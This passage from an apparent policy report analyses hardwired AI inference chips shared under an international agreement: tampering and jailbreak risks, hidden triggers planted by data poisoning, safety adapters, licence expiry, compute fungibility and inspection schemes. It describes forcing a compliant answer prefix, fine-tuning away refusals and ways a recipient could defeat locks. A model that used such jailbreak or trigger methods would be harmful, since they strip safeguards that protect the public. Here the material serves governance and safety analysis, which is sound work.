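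A design that leaves part of the computation to the owner's computer is more exposed to tampering. In Li's ITA design, that computer handles attention and picks each token, so the owner could force an answer to begin with "Certainly, here are the steps". The owner could also alter the model's internal numbers as it runs, though Hossain and colleagues found that such an attack had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

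### Flaws found after manufacture

A jailbreak is one of several flaws that might be discovered only after delivery. The model might also have dangerous knowledge or a hidden trigger, which is a phrase that switches it to different behavior. The developer may not know about a trigger, because an outsider can plant one in the training data. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Outdated facts are easier to deal with, since the owner can put current information in the prompt.

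Apple's products show how long devices with a permanent flaw can stay in use. When an iPhone starts, it runs a small program stored in read-only memory, which checks that the next program has Apple's signature. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a way to bypass this check over a USB cable. It worked on iPhones from the 4S of 2011 to the X of 2017, and Apple could not repair the memory in any of them. Apple's newer chips did not have the flaw, but the company kept selling products with older ones, including the iPad it released in September 2019. Apple still supported that iPad in iPadOS 18, released in September 2024.

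Checkm8 did limited harm because an attacker needs the device in hand, must repeat the attack after every restart, and usually still needs the passcode to read the owner's data. Phone owners also want their phones to be secure, but a country that received AI chips might prefer to keep a flaw that gives it a forbidden capability, so the supplier could not rely on the recipient to install a fix.

### Remedies and who controls them

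A filter on a second processor can check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones, and its operator can update it at any time. But Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. A recipient who runs the filter could disconnect it. The supplier could build the filter into the same chip, but a hardwired filter could not be updated, and one in rewritable memory would need its own protection against tampering.

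**Safety adapters.** A small correction may be enough to restore refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a rank-1 patch for fine-tuned models that have stopped refusing, calculated from the original model without training. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) instead puts a learned prefix before the user's prompt. The prefix adds about 200,000 numbers to a model with 7 billion weights, an increase of 0.003%. Either patch might fit on a hardwired chip with some rewritable memory. But such a patch mainly changes behavior and leaves the dangerous knowledge in the fixed weights, where a new jailbreak might reach it.

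The recipient could also decline to load the patch. To prevent this, the chip would have to stop working without a signed adapter and reject older adapters once a newer one exists. A chip with no outside connection cannot detect that a newer one exists, so adapters would also have to expire.

**Expiry.** Kulp and colleagues at RAND also proposed offline licensing, in which a chip works only with a current license from the supplier. Each license could name the oldest adapter the chip may use. It could also expire after a set number of tokens instead of days, so the owner could not extend it by setting back the chip's clock. For an HC1 running nonstop, 90 days would be about 130 billion tokens.

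These locks are weaker than the fixed weights. A laboratory can't rewire billions of weights, but it might disable a license check by cutting a few wires on each chip. Design mistakes are another risk. In 2025, Google researchers showed that they could forge signatures for microcode patches on several generations of processors from AMD, which now owns Taalas. AMD fixed this with an update, which it could not have done if the faulty check had been permanent.

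The supplier can ask for the old chips back and build a corrected model into replacement chips, which Bajic says takes two months. Replacement is the only remedy that can remove dangerous knowledge, but it fails if the recipient keeps the old chips.

| Remedy | Who controls it | Could a recipient avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a separate processor | Whoever runs the processor | Yes, by disconnecting it |
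| Optional safety adapter | The recipient | Yes, by not loading it |
| Required signed adapter | The supplier | Only by stealing the key, defeating the check or altering the chip |
| Expiry | The supplier | Only in the same ways |
| Recall | The recipient, who has the chips | Yes, by keeping them |
| Replacement | The supplier makes the new chips; the recipient decides whether to return the old ones | Yes, by keeping the old ones |

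### A dangerous capability in 100,000 cards

Suppose a supplier delivers 100,000 cards like HC1, each with the same secret model. A year later, researchers discover a way of prompting the model that produces detailed help with a biological weapon.

If the supplier ran the model on its own servers, it could withdraw the model within days. OpenAI did this in April 2025, reverting GPT-4o to an earlier version because an update had made the model too flattering. If recipients had the weights as an ordinary file, those who cooperated could install a corrected version just as quickly, but others could keep the old one and copy it without limit. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have reversed its release of gpt-oss 120B, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

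With hardwired cards and no locks, recipients who cooperate could update their filters within days, then wait for new cards. The supplier would first need to produce and test a corrected model, which could take months. Making the first new chips would take another two months, and the rest would follow. A wafer has room for about 63 chips of HC1's size, so 100,000 cards would take at least 1,600 wafers. Taalas has not published a price per card, but for a model with 7 billion weights, Li estimates $190 per card at this volume, or up to $400 with more realistic wiring. Replacing every card would then cost $19 million to $40 million.

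A recipient that refused to cooperate could keep its cards but could not copy them unless it recovered the weights, so the supplier would at least know how many dangerous copies exist. Even a small share of the cards could matter, because a recipient that hid 1% of them would have 1,000, enough to generate about 1.5 trillion tokens a day.

Required adapters and 90-day licenses would give the supplier much more control. If preparing a safety adapter took two weeks, every card would have to load it or stop working within 104 days of the discovery. If the adapter proved inadequate, the supplier could stop issuing licenses altogether, but this would also cut off hospitals and schools that had done nothing wrong.

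| Arrangement | Recipients who cooperate | Recipients who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own servers | Corrected within days | Corrected within days |
| Weights on recipients' servers | Corrected within days | Keep the old model and can copy it |
| Hardwired cards without locks | New filter within days, new cards after several months | Keep a fixed number of old cards |
| Hardwired cards with required adapters and 90-day licenses | Safety adapter within weeks, new cards after several months | Lose use of the cards within 104 days, unless they break the locks |

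### Testing before manufacture

Because remedies are slow or can be evaded, a supplier would have to find most flaws before it orders the photomasks. It should test the exact model that will go into the silicon, with its weights already rounded, because rounding to 3 bits could change which requests the model refuses. The supplier can reproduce that version in software on ordinary GPUs.

The most important thing to test is what the model can do once its safeguards have failed. Testers could fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals, as Hossain and colleagues did, then give it search tools and relevant documents and measure how much it helps with dangerous tasks. If it helps little even then, a later jailbreak matters much less, but if it helps a lot, the supplier should not rely on refusals to protect a chip that may stay in use for years. The results would also need a safety margin, because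 people will find better ways to use the same model. Removing dangerous knowledge at this stage may mean filtering the data and training again, so the developer has to decide much earlier what to leave out.

Ordinary testing can put an upper bound on the rate of accidental failures. If a million randomly chosen prompts produce no dangerous answers, the true rate is probably below three in a million. But at that rate, 100,000 cards that each answered 1,000 prompts a day could still produce up to 300 dangerous answers daily. Testing with random prompts also reveals little about what a determined attacker could find.

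Testing cannot rule out a hidden trigger. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so there are more than 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens. Testing them all would take all 100,000 cards about 65 billion years at 170 sequences per second each. The supplier would therefore have to document where the training data came from and who could change it. Recipients would want to examine those records too, since the supplier could have planted a trigger itself.

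Casper and colleagues recommend releasing open-weight models in stages, with limited access first. A supplier could do the same by offering the exact model as an online service for several months and inviting outsiders to attack it. It could then make a few hundred cards before committing to 100,000. Each stage would expose more flaws while they are still cheap to fix, but the delay would leave recipients with an older model.

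## How shared inference chips can free other chips for training

A shared chip can help its owner train other models even if nobody can alter the chip and its model passes every test. A country that already runs AI models on GPUs can move that work to the shared chips and use the GPUs for training. Economists call a resource fungible if its owner can switch it between uses, and have long studied this problem in foreign aid.

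### How aid for one purpose pays for another

Suppose a government spends $60 million on education and $40 million on defense. A donor then gives it $40 million for education, and it spends the whole gift on schools. To keep the same balance as before, the government would put $84 million of its new $140 million total into education. The gift covers $40 million of that, so the government can cut its own education spending to $44 million and move $16 million to defense. An audit of the gift alone would not detect this shift.

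In *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (1998), Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu tested how often governments do this, using data on 14 developing countries from 1971 to 1990. They compared how a dollar of aid for a sector and a dollar of general revenue each affected spending in that sector. Suppose a government puts 10 cents of any extra dollar into education. If a dollar of education aid also raises education spending by only 10 cents, the aid is fully fungible. If it raises education spending by a full dollar, the aid is not fungible. Governments that received cheap loans for agriculture, education and energy moved some of their own money out of those sectors, but they spent loans for transport and communication entirely as the lenders intended.

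Estimates vary with the sample and the type of aid. For total government spending, Feyzioglu and colleagues found no fungibility in their 14 countries, but did find it when they added more countries. In a doctoral dissertation covering 67 countries, Kaya (2009) estimated that almost 70% of total aid was fungible. *Is foreign aid fungible?* separates money that passes through the recipient's budget from aid that bypasses it, such as technical cooperation, in which donors provide expertise. Technical cooperation displaced little or none of the recipients' own spending on education and health.

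Inference chips can cause displacement even though they arrive as goods instead of money, because they can do the same work as the recipient's GPUs. A foreign expert, by contrast, may do work that the government would never have paid for. The aid studies show that displacement is common, but they can't be used to estimate a rate for chips.

A country that uses no GPUs for inference has none to move to training when it receives inference chips. Similarly, a government that spends none of its own money on education has none to move elsewhere when education aid arrives.

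### A model for compute

Suppose a recipient has G GPUs and uses a share s of them for inference. It receives inference chips that can do the work of R of its GPUs. A fraction f of this new capacity takes over work that the GPUs were doing, and the rest serves new uses. The number of GPUs that become available for training is

the smaller of fR and sG

because the recipient can't free more GPUs than it was using for inference.

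With G = 10,000 and s = 0.6, the recipient starts with 6,000 GPUs on inference and 4,000 on training. If R = 4,000 and f = 0.5, the new chips free 2,000 GPUs, which raises the number used for training to 6,000. Although the delivered chips cannot train models, the recipient gains almost as many training GPUs as the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. If the freed GPUs were H800s, they could repeat that model's main training stage in about eight weeks.

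The education example suggests a starting guess for f. If the recipient keeps 60% of its total capacity on inference, 8,400 of the new total of 14,000 will go there and 5,600 to training. It moves 1,600 GPUs to training, so f is 0.4. A recipient that keeps its old balance has f = 1 − s, as long as it has enough GPUs on inference to move. One that cares mainly about training would have a higher f.

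R is harder to estimate because it depends on the workload. At the speeds reported for the two chips, a thousand HC1s could replace more than 28,000 B200s that each serve one user at a time, but only about 170 that each serve many at once. The lower figure is probably more realistic, since a country short of GPUs would already have each one serve many users at once.

R can also shrink over time. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6 times. Each unit of compute therefore ran about 1.8 times as many agents. Some of that gain may have come from newer chips, but better software also helps GPUs that a country already owns. A hardwired chip would benefit much less, so the number of GPUs it could replace would fall each year.

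### Recipients in different positions

A country that neither owns nor rents GPUs has none to free for training, however many inference chips it receives. G has to include rented chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At $2 per GPU-hour, renting 2,000 GPUs for inference costs a country $35 million a year. If shared chips took over that work, the country could spend the money on renting GPUs for training instead, which would cover about six runs at DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million each.

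If a country has many people waiting to use AI, the new chips may serve them first, so f starts low and rises as the waiting list gets shorter. A country with idle GPUs could already have trained on them, so shared inference chips would add little to its training capacity until it found uses for those GPUs. Somala describes Chinese companies that bought large stocks of GPUs in 2023 and left many of them underused after giving up on building their own models.

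The number of GPUs that hardwired chips can free for training depends partly on how good their built-in model is. A recipient whose own models are much better would move only its simple work, such as sorting messages, to the new chips. If a quarter of its inference is that simple, the chips can free at most a quarter of its 6,000 inference GPUs, or 1,500. Programmable inference chips don't have this limit because the recipient can load its own best model onto them. Hardwiring a modest model therefore reduces the number of GPUs freed for training, but it also makes the chips less useful to the recipient.

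Electricity can be a tighter limit than chips. In September 2026, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, spoke of "a huge shortage of the power and labour" that AI needs (Muppidi and Huang, *Future in motion*). Suppose the recipient in the example can't get more power than its 10,000 GPUs already use. If the new chips draw a tenth as much power as the 4,000 GPUs they are equivalent to, the recipient has to switch off 400 GPUs to run them all, and its training fleet grows by 1,600 instead of 2,000. If they draw half as much, it has to switch off 2,000, and the training fleet doesn't grow.

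HC1 could fall on either side of that line, because it would save a lot of power on work for one user at a time but probably none on bulk work.

GPUs also differ in how useful they are for training. In large training runs, the fastest chips wait for the slowest at each step. Tom's Hardware reports, citing the financial firm Mirae Asset, that xAI moved its main training work to a newer cluster with a single generation of GPUs. Its older cluster, Colossus 1, mixes hardware generations and now runs inference for Anthropic. If a recipient already runs inference on its worst GPUs, shared inference chips would free those first, so 2,000 freed GPUs might be only as useful for training as a far smaller number of its better ones.

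### How laboratories divide their compute

The share s varies widely between companies. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing is some of the best evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Free users may have added another 7 percentage points in 2026 and 5 in 2025.

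Epoch AI took its figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' listing documents. For OpenAI, it relies on press reports, which suggest a roughly even split between research and serving users in 2025, with more going to research in 2024. The last column of the table shows how much research and training compute could grow if shared chips took over all the work of serving users.

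| Company and period | Share of compute spending that serves users | Largest possible growth in research and training compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 100% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Up to 49% | 95% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to 34% | 51% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 21% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 5% | 5% |

These shares probably understate s, because research also involves a lot of inference. Companies run models to write training data, test new versions and help their own staff. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips.

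Most of the freed GPUs would probably not go into a final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. An agreement that banned only large training runs would not restrict this research. A state that already knew what to build could skip most of the experiments and put all its extra GPUs into one run.

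Sources disagree about how quickly a company can move chips between uses. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which suggests that moving chips is easy. An anonymous reader commenting on ChinaTalk argues that research and inference don't trade off so directly, because each research team gets a compute budget in advance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds that a developer may not control the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, in which case it can't switch them to research. These obstacles would slow displacement but probably not prevent it, since companies can change budgets and contracts. The filing is stronger evidence than the comment, although it covers only one company.

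Nobody appears to have published a similar split for a whole country, and the figures for the companies above are a poor guide to one. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A country without a large AI laboratory might use 90% of its GPUs for inference. If it had 10,000 GPUs, 1,000 would be used for training, and freeing 2,000 more from inference would triple that number.

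### What the supplier gives up

Making inference chips can also reduce the number of training chips that factories produce, if both need the same scarce parts. The most important of these parts is HBM, which accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM, a third as much as a Rubin GPU, so 4,000 H20s use as much as 1,333 Rubins. Microsoft's Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes, so 4,000 of them use as much as 3,000 Rubins. These comparisons are approximate because newer GPUs use newer generations of HBM.

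HC1 competes much less with training chips for parts and production capacity. The Kaitchup explains that it needs no HBM and no advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory stacks. HC1 takes up a lot of wafer area, but it uses an older process than current GPUs do. That process is a refinement of the one TSMC used for the A100, so a supplier could in principle use the same production lines to make older-style GPUs, but those GPUs would also need HBM and advanced packaging.

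HNLPU, the unbuilt design for gpt-oss 120B, would compete more directly than HC1 because it needs HBM and a newer process. The competition may still be modest, because one HNLPU system can serve many users. A hardwired chip for a large model could avoid HBM only by keeping the whole KV cache in SRAM, which would limit how much text it could handle at once.

Making inference chips on spare, older production lines is cheap for a supplier, but it worsens displacement worldwide. If every HBM-based inference chip means fewer training chips for someone else, that loss partly offsets the GPUs the recipient frees for training. HC1s made on otherwise idle lines have no such offset, so the world's total training capacity grows by the full number of GPUs freed.

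### Trade-ins, caps and other limits

The supplier could begin by counting the recipient's GPUs, perhaps through a chip registry, which an agreement might need anyway. Aid donors have similarly tried to estimate from past budgets what a government would have spent without aid. Feyzioglu and colleagues explain that this is difficult because budgets change a lot from year to year, donors coordinate poorly, and some aid never passes through the budget. A country's stock of GPUs can also change quickly, and the country may have several suppliers or rent chips abroad. The supplier would also have to keep counting after delivery, because free inference chips leave the recipient with more money to buy GPUs.

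The supplier could ask the recipient to hand over some GPUs instead of only counting them. The table shows how this would affect the recipient with 10,000 GPUs. The third column gives the largest training fleet it could have without reducing inference below its original level. The last column gives its inference capacity, measured in GPUs, if it keeps training on 4,000.

| Arrangement | GPUs left | Largest training fleet | Inference capacity |
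|---|---|---|---|
| No delivery | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Deliver 4,000, no conditions | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Deliver 4,000, take back 2,000 GPUs | 8,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Deliver 4,000, take back 4,000 GPUs | 6,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Deliver 12,000, take back 6,000 GPUs | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Deliver only 400, no conditions | 10,000 | 4,400 | 6,400 |

Taking back 2,000 GPUs prevents growth in the training fleet only if f is 0.5, and the recipient chooses f. Taking back 4,000 prevents it for any f, but the recipient would gain no inference capacity and so would have little reason to agree. A much larger exchange looks better for both sides. If the supplier delivers inference chips equivalent to 12,000 GPUs and takes back all 6,000 inference GPUs, the recipient doubles its inference capacity and has no inference GPUs left to move to training.

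The large exchange has its own problems. The recipient would hand over its worst GPUs if it could, so the supplier would have to measure them by computing power. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,000 H20s match only about 300 H100s. The recipient could also no longer run its own models on those GPUs and, at least if the replacements were hardwired, would depend on its supplier for new models. If the supplier then trained on the GPUs it took back, the world's training capacity wouldn't fall.

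A cap on deliveries is simpler. If the supplier delivers only 400 GPUs' worth of chips, the training fleet can't grow by more than 10%, even if f is 1. But the recipient's inference capacity also grows by less than 7%, which isn't much to offer in exchange for accepting limits on AI development.

Giving chips only to countries with few GPUs is the most reliable option, because sG is small no matter how many inference chips they receive. A country with 200 H800s would need about a year and a half to repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training stage, even if it switched them all to training. Giving it enough inference chips for every school and hospital would not change that, but the supplier would still have to limit the country's later purchases and rentals of GPUs. This option does little about the countries that matter most to an agreement on AI development, since they have many GPUs.

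For them, the supplier could limit training directly. Feyzioglu and colleagues suggest that donors tie aid to the recipient's whole spending program instead of a single project. Similarly, an agreement could cap all training in the recipient country, whichever chips it uses. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, recommends combining limits on training compute with controls on who can run which queries, and on what scale. A supplier could control queries by offering inference over the internet from its own servers. This would free the recipient's GPUs from inference just as effectively as sending chips, but the supplier could withdraw the service if the recipient broke the agreement.

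### Inference as a help to AI development

Inference can also speed up AI development without freeing any GPUs. In arguing for tighter export controls, Somala gives three reasons for this. Reasoning models answer better when they have more compute for each question, and their best answers can serve as training data for stronger models. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need inference the whole time they work. More inference capacity also lets a laboratory run more automated researchers at once, although the laboratory still needs training chips for the experiments they propose.

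How much this helps depends on the chip. A thousand cards as fast as HC1 could generate 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek-V3 trained on, in about ten days. Most of that text would be of little use for training a strong model if it came from a small model like Llama 3.1 8B, but text from a strong hardwired model could be valuable, at least after filtering.

Programmable inference chips can contribute to training more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that worked. Generating the attempts is inference, and Denain and Wu call this kind of training "inference-heavy". A recipient could load the latest weights onto the shared chips after each update, use them to generate the attempts, and keep its GPUs for the backward pass. A hardwired chip can't be updated with the new weights, except for changes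 small enough to fit in an adapter.

Under a sharing agreement, the supplier has promised to provide much of the inference capacity that Somala wants to deny a rival. Chatham House notes that countries gain from spreading AI through their economies even when the models are small. The supplier could favor such uses by hardwiring a model that is good at translation or office work but poor at AI research. A country with many GPUs of its own would probably want a more capable model, and one capable enough to persuade it to join might also help its AI researchers.

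## Supplying and inspecting the chips under an international agreement

States that agree to limit AI training would probably still want to run existing models. Published proposals allow this, but nearly all rely on monitoring ordinary chips instead of supplying chips that cannot train.

### What existing proposals say about inference

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a full treaty text. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Existing models could keep running. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility and accept continuous on-site verification. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check the declarations. They could also restrict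 the chips' speed, number formats or links. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing even then, the owner would have to switch them off.

The draft offers access to chips as an incentive to join. Sales of AI chips would be approved by default for members and denied by default for everyone else. Members would therefore get ordinary AI chips under supervision. The articles on chip production and chip use do not mention chips that cannot train models.

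*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes closest to proposing "inference-only chips", which it lists as a possible tool. It rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. In a later passage, Scher and Thiergart put the lead time at two years or more, plus time for mass production, and warn that the task may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible". Such a chip would have to withstand future training methods, including ones designed specifically for it. Their examples are Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu, all of which accept new weights, and they cite a 2023 blog post about using Inferentia for training. They are more hopeful about domestic regulation, since companies have fewer resources than states and are more likely to have whistleblowers.

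In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues examined agreements to share AI chips, cloud computing, finished models or online access to models. They consider such transfers about as verifiable as past deals over civilian nuclear technology, provided the supplier can tolerate the remaining risk of misuse. In their version of chip sharing, the recipient would get ordinary chips and would have to show that it was not reselling them or passing them on.

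Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024, also leave the chip able to train. A secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could record the chip's work, limit the number of operations or control which other chips it communicates with. An international authority could later update the rules the processor enforces.

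Nobody appears to have published a proposal to share hardwired chips under an agreement, or a procedure for inspecting them. An inspection procedure would have to be adapted from plans for other hardware.

### From choosing a model to replacing the chips

The supplier and the recipient would first agree on a model. The draft's limits on training narrow the choice. OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train gpt-oss 120B, which is over the limit, so the states could hardwire that model but nobody could train a successor on the same scale. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations, and a successor on that scale could still be trained with approval.

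After testing the exact rounded weights, the supplier would publish a cryptographic commitment to them, which is a short string calculated from the weights. In practice, any change to the weights would change the string, so the supplier could not quietly substitute another model before manufacture.

If the weights are public, the recipient can run its own tests. If they are secret, the two sides could use a neutral data center like the one Harack and colleagues propose for sensitive checks. Both sides would verify the building and its hardware, and human assessors inside could examine the model and report only whether it passed. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code at tightly controlled sites.

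Inspectors would follow the chips from the factory through packaging and assembly, as the draft agreement already requires for AI chips. On a chip like Taalas's HC1, the weights depend on two metal layers, so inspectors would compare the masks for those layers with the committed weights. Because HC1 nearly fills the largest area a mask can print, every chip on a wafer gets the same pattern, and a supplier would need another set of masks to alter a few chips.

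Inspectors would also need to see the circuits around the ROM. Harack and colleagues expect chip designers and factories to resist this sort of access because it could reveal trade secrets.

**Sampling.** Since X-rays are too slow for checking whole chips, inspectors would have to destroy the ones they examine, and Harack and colleagues write that nobody can prove two advanced chips identical. Both sides would therefore pick chips at random and take them apart. If a share *f* of the chips differs from the agreed design, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is about

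1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

In a delivery of 100,000 cards with 1% altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an altered card. If only 0.1% are altered, the same chance requires a sample of 3,000. If only one card is altered, no sample of reasonable size is likely to find it. One altered card may not matter in a school, but it could in a defense ministry.

Photographing both weight layers on 300 chips would take about 930 days on one of the 91-beam microscopes, so inspectors would probably photograph a few chips and test the others by running them. According to Taalas, HC1's arithmetic is fully digital, so a software copy should give the same answers if both always choose the most probable token. One card could generate 61 million tokens in an hour. Comparing the outputs would expose a substituted model, but not a hidden trigger that was missing from the test prompts.

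**Delivery and registration.** Under the draft agreement, the sender would announce each transfer at least 14 days ahead, and inspectors could watch it. The recipient would register the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in its large clusters, and update the register every 90 days. Harack and colleagues mention that inspectors could identify chips cheaply and without electronics by applying glitter glue and photographing the pattern, which is very hard to copy.

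The recipient would hand over its old cards as replacements arrived. The draft counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and bans salvaging parts without permission. That rule would help protect secret models, since someone could examine a discarded chip under a microscope.

### What inspectors would have to confirm

| Type of chip | What to establish before delivery | What to check afterwards |
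|---|---|---|
| Inference-specialized | Memory, links, and any limits in the software | Location, number, links to other chips, and the work they do |
| Fixed-architecture | The same, and whether the circuits block the backward pass | The same, plus loaded weights and nearby processors that could calculate gradients |
| Hardwired, with adapters | Weights in true ROM, one-way arithmetic, the amount of rewritable memory, and any signature check | Number of chips; adapters, if the supplier wants to protect the safeguards |
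| Hardwired, without adapters | The same, and no way to write to the KV cache | Number of chips, if the weights are secret or the supplier may recall them |

For a hardwired chip, inspectors need to establish how the factory made it. The owner can't change that, so inspectors don't have to keep returning to check whether someone is training a new model on it. For a reloadable chip, they need to know what the owner is using it for, which can change from one day to the next.

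Adapters are a small exception. The adapter run described earlier, with 160 million tokens on HC1, would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/4,000 of the threshold at which the draft agreement requires approval. Inspectors would monitor adapters to protect the model's safeguards, not to enforce the limit on training.

A speed test would also give inspectors good evidence without a microscope. A Groq 3 LPU has too little SRAM to hold HC1's model, and a Rubin GPU's HBM is too slow to supply the weights at 17,000 tokens per second for one user. A single card that reaches this speed with the right answers almost certainly stores its weights in something denser than SRAM. That memory could still be rewritable, so inspectors would have to cut open a few chips to be sure. They would also look for stacks of HBM, in case the card was drafting several tokens at a time to read its weights less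 often.

The supplier would already know most of this because it ordered the chips. The inspections would mainly reassure the recipient and the other members of the agreement, who might suspect the supplier of arming an ally.

Those members would also have to revise the treaty's definitions. The draft's notes suggest identifying AI chips partly by their large HBM, which HC1 lacks. If inspectors compared chips by arithmetic speed instead, about 58 HC1s would reach the threshold of 16 H100s, so a data center with 60 HC1s would be continuously monitored even though it could not train a model. An exemption for approved hardwired chips would solve this. Inspectors would still have to watch the recipient's GPUs, because the new chips might free them for training.

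### Compared with GPUs under monitoring

| | GPUs with inspectors and sensors | GPUs with FlexHEG | Hardwired chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusiveness | Continuous access to the site, and sometimes to code | A secure processor checks the work, perhaps without revealing its location | Close inspection at the factory, little afterwards |
| Readiness | Inspections and cameras within a year; reruns of declared work in one to five years | One to three years to add to existing chips, two to five for new ones | Small models now, but no chip made for this purpose |
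| Flexibility | Any approved model | Any approved model, with rules that can change | One model, perhaps with adapters |
| If the controls fail | The owner can train at once | The owner can train at once | The main weights still cannot change |

The times for GPUs are Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates. A year later, the draft agreement said its authors knew of no significant progress on controls inside the chips, and it still estimated that these would take two to five years. Ordinary inspections could begin much sooner but are hard to scale. Harack and colleagues point out that millions of AI chips already exist, too many for inspectors to examine each one often and in detail.

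Monitoring a GPU's work can also reveal what it is about. *Article VII* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online version of the draft's article on chip use, notes that states will not want inspectors to see military secrets or users' data. A hospital with hardwired chips would face less of this risk because inspectors would not need to monitor its computing.

Scher and Thiergart describe a software equivalent of a hardwired chip. An international authority approves specific programs, such as one that runs a particular Llama model on a particular server, and the GPU can run only those programs. The recipient could change models whenever the authority approved a new one, which makes this a much better product than a fixed chip as long as the lock works. If the lock fails, or if a new government expels the inspectors, the owner has a working training cluster. The draft acknowledges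 that leaving AI chips in existence gives other states little time to react to such a breakout.

Monitored GPUs are probably the better choice for states that accept permanent inspection. Hardwired chips make more sense for a state that refuses inspectors, or one whose government might not last. They could also be an exception to the draft's near-ban on selling AI chips to states outside the agreement.

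### What a small fixed model could do for the recipient

Most of the encouraging field evidence comes from large models accessed over the internet. In 2025, Korom and colleagues reported on 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where OpenAI's GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes and flagged possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's strongest model by then, which suggests that a health service can benefit from a model that is not the newest, though the study does not show that an 8-billion-weight model would do as well.

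A model's size matters a lot for medical knowledge. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's MedGemma scores 64.4% with 4 billion weights and 87.7% with 27 billion. But a useful service takes more than medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and let some of them consult a chatbot. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but the people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

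De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which students used Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. The students' scores on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills rose by 0.31 standard deviations compared with those of other students. A small model might be good enough for the simpler language exercises, but a weaker tutor might not produce the same gain.

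Office work in government looks easier. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, Copilot users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, mostly on tasks such as drafting and summarizing. However, a separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence of higher productivity.

A small fixed model is most plausible for sorting messages, filling in forms, drafting routine letters and answering questions from a document in the prompt, all of which staff can check quickly. Diagnosis, legal advice and difficult programming need a larger model. Questions about benefit rules, drug shortages or a new outbreak need current information. The owner can supply this in the prompt, but the model must be good enough to use it.

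**Languages.** Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.1, none of them African. IrokoBench (Adelani and colleagues), a test in 17 African languages, found that the best open model reached only 63% of GPT-4o's performance. Translating the questions into English first helped some of the larger models. An adapter probably could not teach a small model a language that barely appeared in its training data, so the supplier would need to hardwire a different model. By the earlier rough estimate, new masks for two layers would cost about $1.2 million, and several Swahili-speaking countries could share that cost.

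A clinic could adapt the model to local practice by putting its national treatment guidelines in the prompt, but a guide of 10,000 tokens would need about 330 megabytes of KV cache even at 4 bits per number. That is two-thirds of the SRAM on a Groq 3 LPU, and HC1 may have less. The clinic would therefore need search software to pick out the relevant pages.

The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and a chip installed on site works without the internet. But a clinic would leave HC1 idle nearly all day. If it held 100 consultations a day at 1,000 tokens each, it would need 100,000 tokens, which HC1 generates in six seconds. An ordinary laptop at ten tokens per second would finish in under three hours. HC1's speed would be more useful in a city call center or a ministry that serves many people at once, but such places are more likely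 to have a good connection already.

### The recipient's objections

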